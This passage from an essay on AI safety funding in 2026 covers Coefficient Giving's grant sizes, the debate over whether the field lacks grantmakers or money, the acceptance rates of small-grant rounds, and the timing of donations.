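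The growth in giving in 2026 has probably weakened the claim. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient's giving rose 2.4-fold, while everyone else's rose 5.4-fold, or 3.8-fold without the OpenAI Foundation. If all the other funders' money went to opportunities that Good Ventures leaves open, the logarithmic model of safety spending implies that the range of 2–5 would fall to about 0.9–2.3, or 1.3–3.2 without the Foundation.

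Much of the new money surely went elsewhere. A fund that shares Coefficient's preferences doesn't help a conservative policy group, and a $1 million donation to that group could still do far more good than Good Ventures' marginal grant. In a May 2026 discussion of his post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), Coefficient grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser still described outside money as scarcer than Coefficient's for groups trying to diversify their funding.

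The ratio could also rise because Coefficient's own marginal grants became less valuable. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) reports that Coefficient halved the main cost-effectiveness threshold for its global health giving in 2026. If it did the same for AI, its marginal AI grants would be half as valuable, and the ratio for an unchanged outside opportunity would double. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much good a grant does, which a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets needs to know.

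### Too few grantmakers, or too little money?

Muehlhauser argues in his post that the field needs grantmakers more than money. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few advisers could find and vet projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he argued, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

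The shortage matters most for what grantmakers call active grantmaking. Coefficient's staff identify something the field lacks, such as another specialist auditor, then look for a founder and help them start, rather than waiting for applications. This takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant. Coefficient closed one of its calls for proposals to make room for this work.

The post was a recruitment advertisement, and readers challenged it at length. Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and about 50 made grants, or 28 workers per grantmaker. He thought one grantmaker could handle more than that, especially as many workers are at labs and don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the relevant number was how many people could work on safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch was unconvinced,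 and suggested that if money was so plentiful, some grantmakers should do safety work themselves.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that he could immediately name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time evaluators who spend a month or two directing millions of dollars to such groups. He argued that if this evaluation was easy, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it was too hard to do well, the fund might be doing harm.

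lukeprog answered that a good group can lack money for several reasons. It may be looking for other funders, or its next project may be useful but below Coefficient's standard. It may have developed new plans since its last grant, or be waiting for someone to review its renewal. Only the last two are a shortage of grantmakers. A group looking for other funders has a shortage of the right money, and a group whose next project falls below the standard isn't, in Coefficient's view, short of anything worth funding.

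Coefficient's hiring standards are part of the problem. It received more than 1,500 applications for these and related jobs, according to a rejection email that one reader posted, yet it routinely hires fewer people than it planned because too few candidates meet its standard. Managers' time is scarce too. A funder that thinks an unfilled post delays tens of millions of dollars in funding could accept weaker candidates, or give more people small budgets and promote those who do well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something similar by letting about 40 people each approve fast grants from budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000.

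Later events suggest that staff time limited Coefficient's grantmaking less than it seemed to in May. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, about as much as in all of 2025. It still named staff time as its main constraint in September, but simpler approvals and larger grants had let the same staff commit much more money.

Hiring more grantmakers may not help much if there are few good projects to fund. The real limit may be absorptive capacity, the amount a field can spend well with the people and organisations it has. Peter Favaloro agreed that Open Philanthropy had once had too few technical grantmakers, but was also surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to fund at the time. Aaron Scher, another reader of Muehlhauser's post, thought the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants. In that case, more grantmakers would help only by creating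 good organisations that wouldn't otherwise exist, and Scher had seen little evidence of how often they succeed at this. Muehlhauser reported strong success in the post but gave no success rate.

### Hundreds of applicants for small grants

People who apply for $30,000 grants describe the field differently from Coefficient's grantmakers. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for a $1 million round and funded 33. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, chose eight from more than 100. The UK's Alignment Project, run by AISI, accepted a similar share of applicants but gave much larger grants. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports similar selectivity for a program that covers many causes besides AI.

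| Round | Applications | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai | 581 | 33 | 5.7% |
| ACX Grants, all causes | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |
| Alignment Project | Over 800 | 60 | Under 7.5% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | Over 100 | 8 | Under 8% |

A low success rate for grant applications can mean that money is short or that applying is easy. One person may send the same proposal to five funders, and AI tools have made plausible proposals quick to write. Astral Codex Ten's reasons for rejecting good ideas included having too little money and being unable to evaluate some of them in enough depth.

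The figures from grantmaking.ai are more informative because reviewers endorsed 91 of the projects. If all 33 winners were among them, another 58 had a reviewer's support and received nothing, though an endorsement doesn't prove that a project is worthwhile. Funding those 58 at the average award of about $30,000 would have cost less than $1.8 million, or 0.1% of what the main funders expect to give in 2026.

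Grantmakers and money for small projects can both be in short supply, because small applications take far more work per dollar than large ones. If each of the 581 applications took an hour to assess, the round needed 581 hours to distribute $1 million. At that rate, distributing $1 billion would take 290 people a year. Coefficient has about 75 people working on AI safety, so it makes sense for it to prefer a $160 million grant that it can settle in six weeks.

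BlueDot has started to fill some of the gap in small grants. Until 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the main sources of these grants, made 100–200 mostly small grants a year, worth $5–6 million. It recorded only 20 grants in 2025, worth $1.2 million, and closed in August 2026, even though the field's total funding was rising. BlueDot has made more than 1,200 grants in 2026, worth about $9 million. Most are very small. Its rapid grants average about $3,000, but its 95 grants for people changing careers average nearly $60,000.

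Applicants, like grantmakers, have a stake in this argument. Someone whose proposal was rejected is likely to think the field needs money, and a grantmaker with a long queue of applications is likely to think it needs grantmakers.

### Giving now or later

*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025) illustrates the case for giving before new money arrives. In its example, a charity expects $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year, and a donor with $200,000 can give it all now or half in each year. Kaufman calculates that the second $100,000 would increase the charity's funding by 9% if given this year, but by only 1% if given next year.

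The argument relies more on the value of steady funding than on diminishing returns. A charity whose income jumps tenfold has to find offices, managers and staff all at once. If it gets some of the money a year earlier, it can hire a few people who will be ready to train the rest.

Kaufman works for a non-profit that could gain from earlier donations, but he was also deciding when to give his own money. He said he could be wrong if Anthropic failed, its stock market debut took years, or its employees preferred other causes. The debut has since happened, but the employees' choices are still unknown.

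His advice looks good so far. The main funders' giving more than tripled in 2026, before charities received any of the shares that Anthropic listed. Under the logarithmic model, a donor who waited from 2025 to 2026 would have needed an investment return of about 230% to do as much good as by giving in 2025, assuming that AI progress had not made safety work more valuable.

Coefficient Giving adds that organisations need time to hire and plan. It benefits if founders feel hurried, because it wants them to apply for its money. But it has also sped up its own spending, which is better evidence of its beliefs than an appeal to other donors would be.

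The same spending weakens the case for further donations. Redwood has funding for two years and Epoch for three, so a gift to either in December 2026 might do little until 2028, by which time the new donors may have arrived. But an applicant whom grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed and did not fund could use $30,000 immediately.
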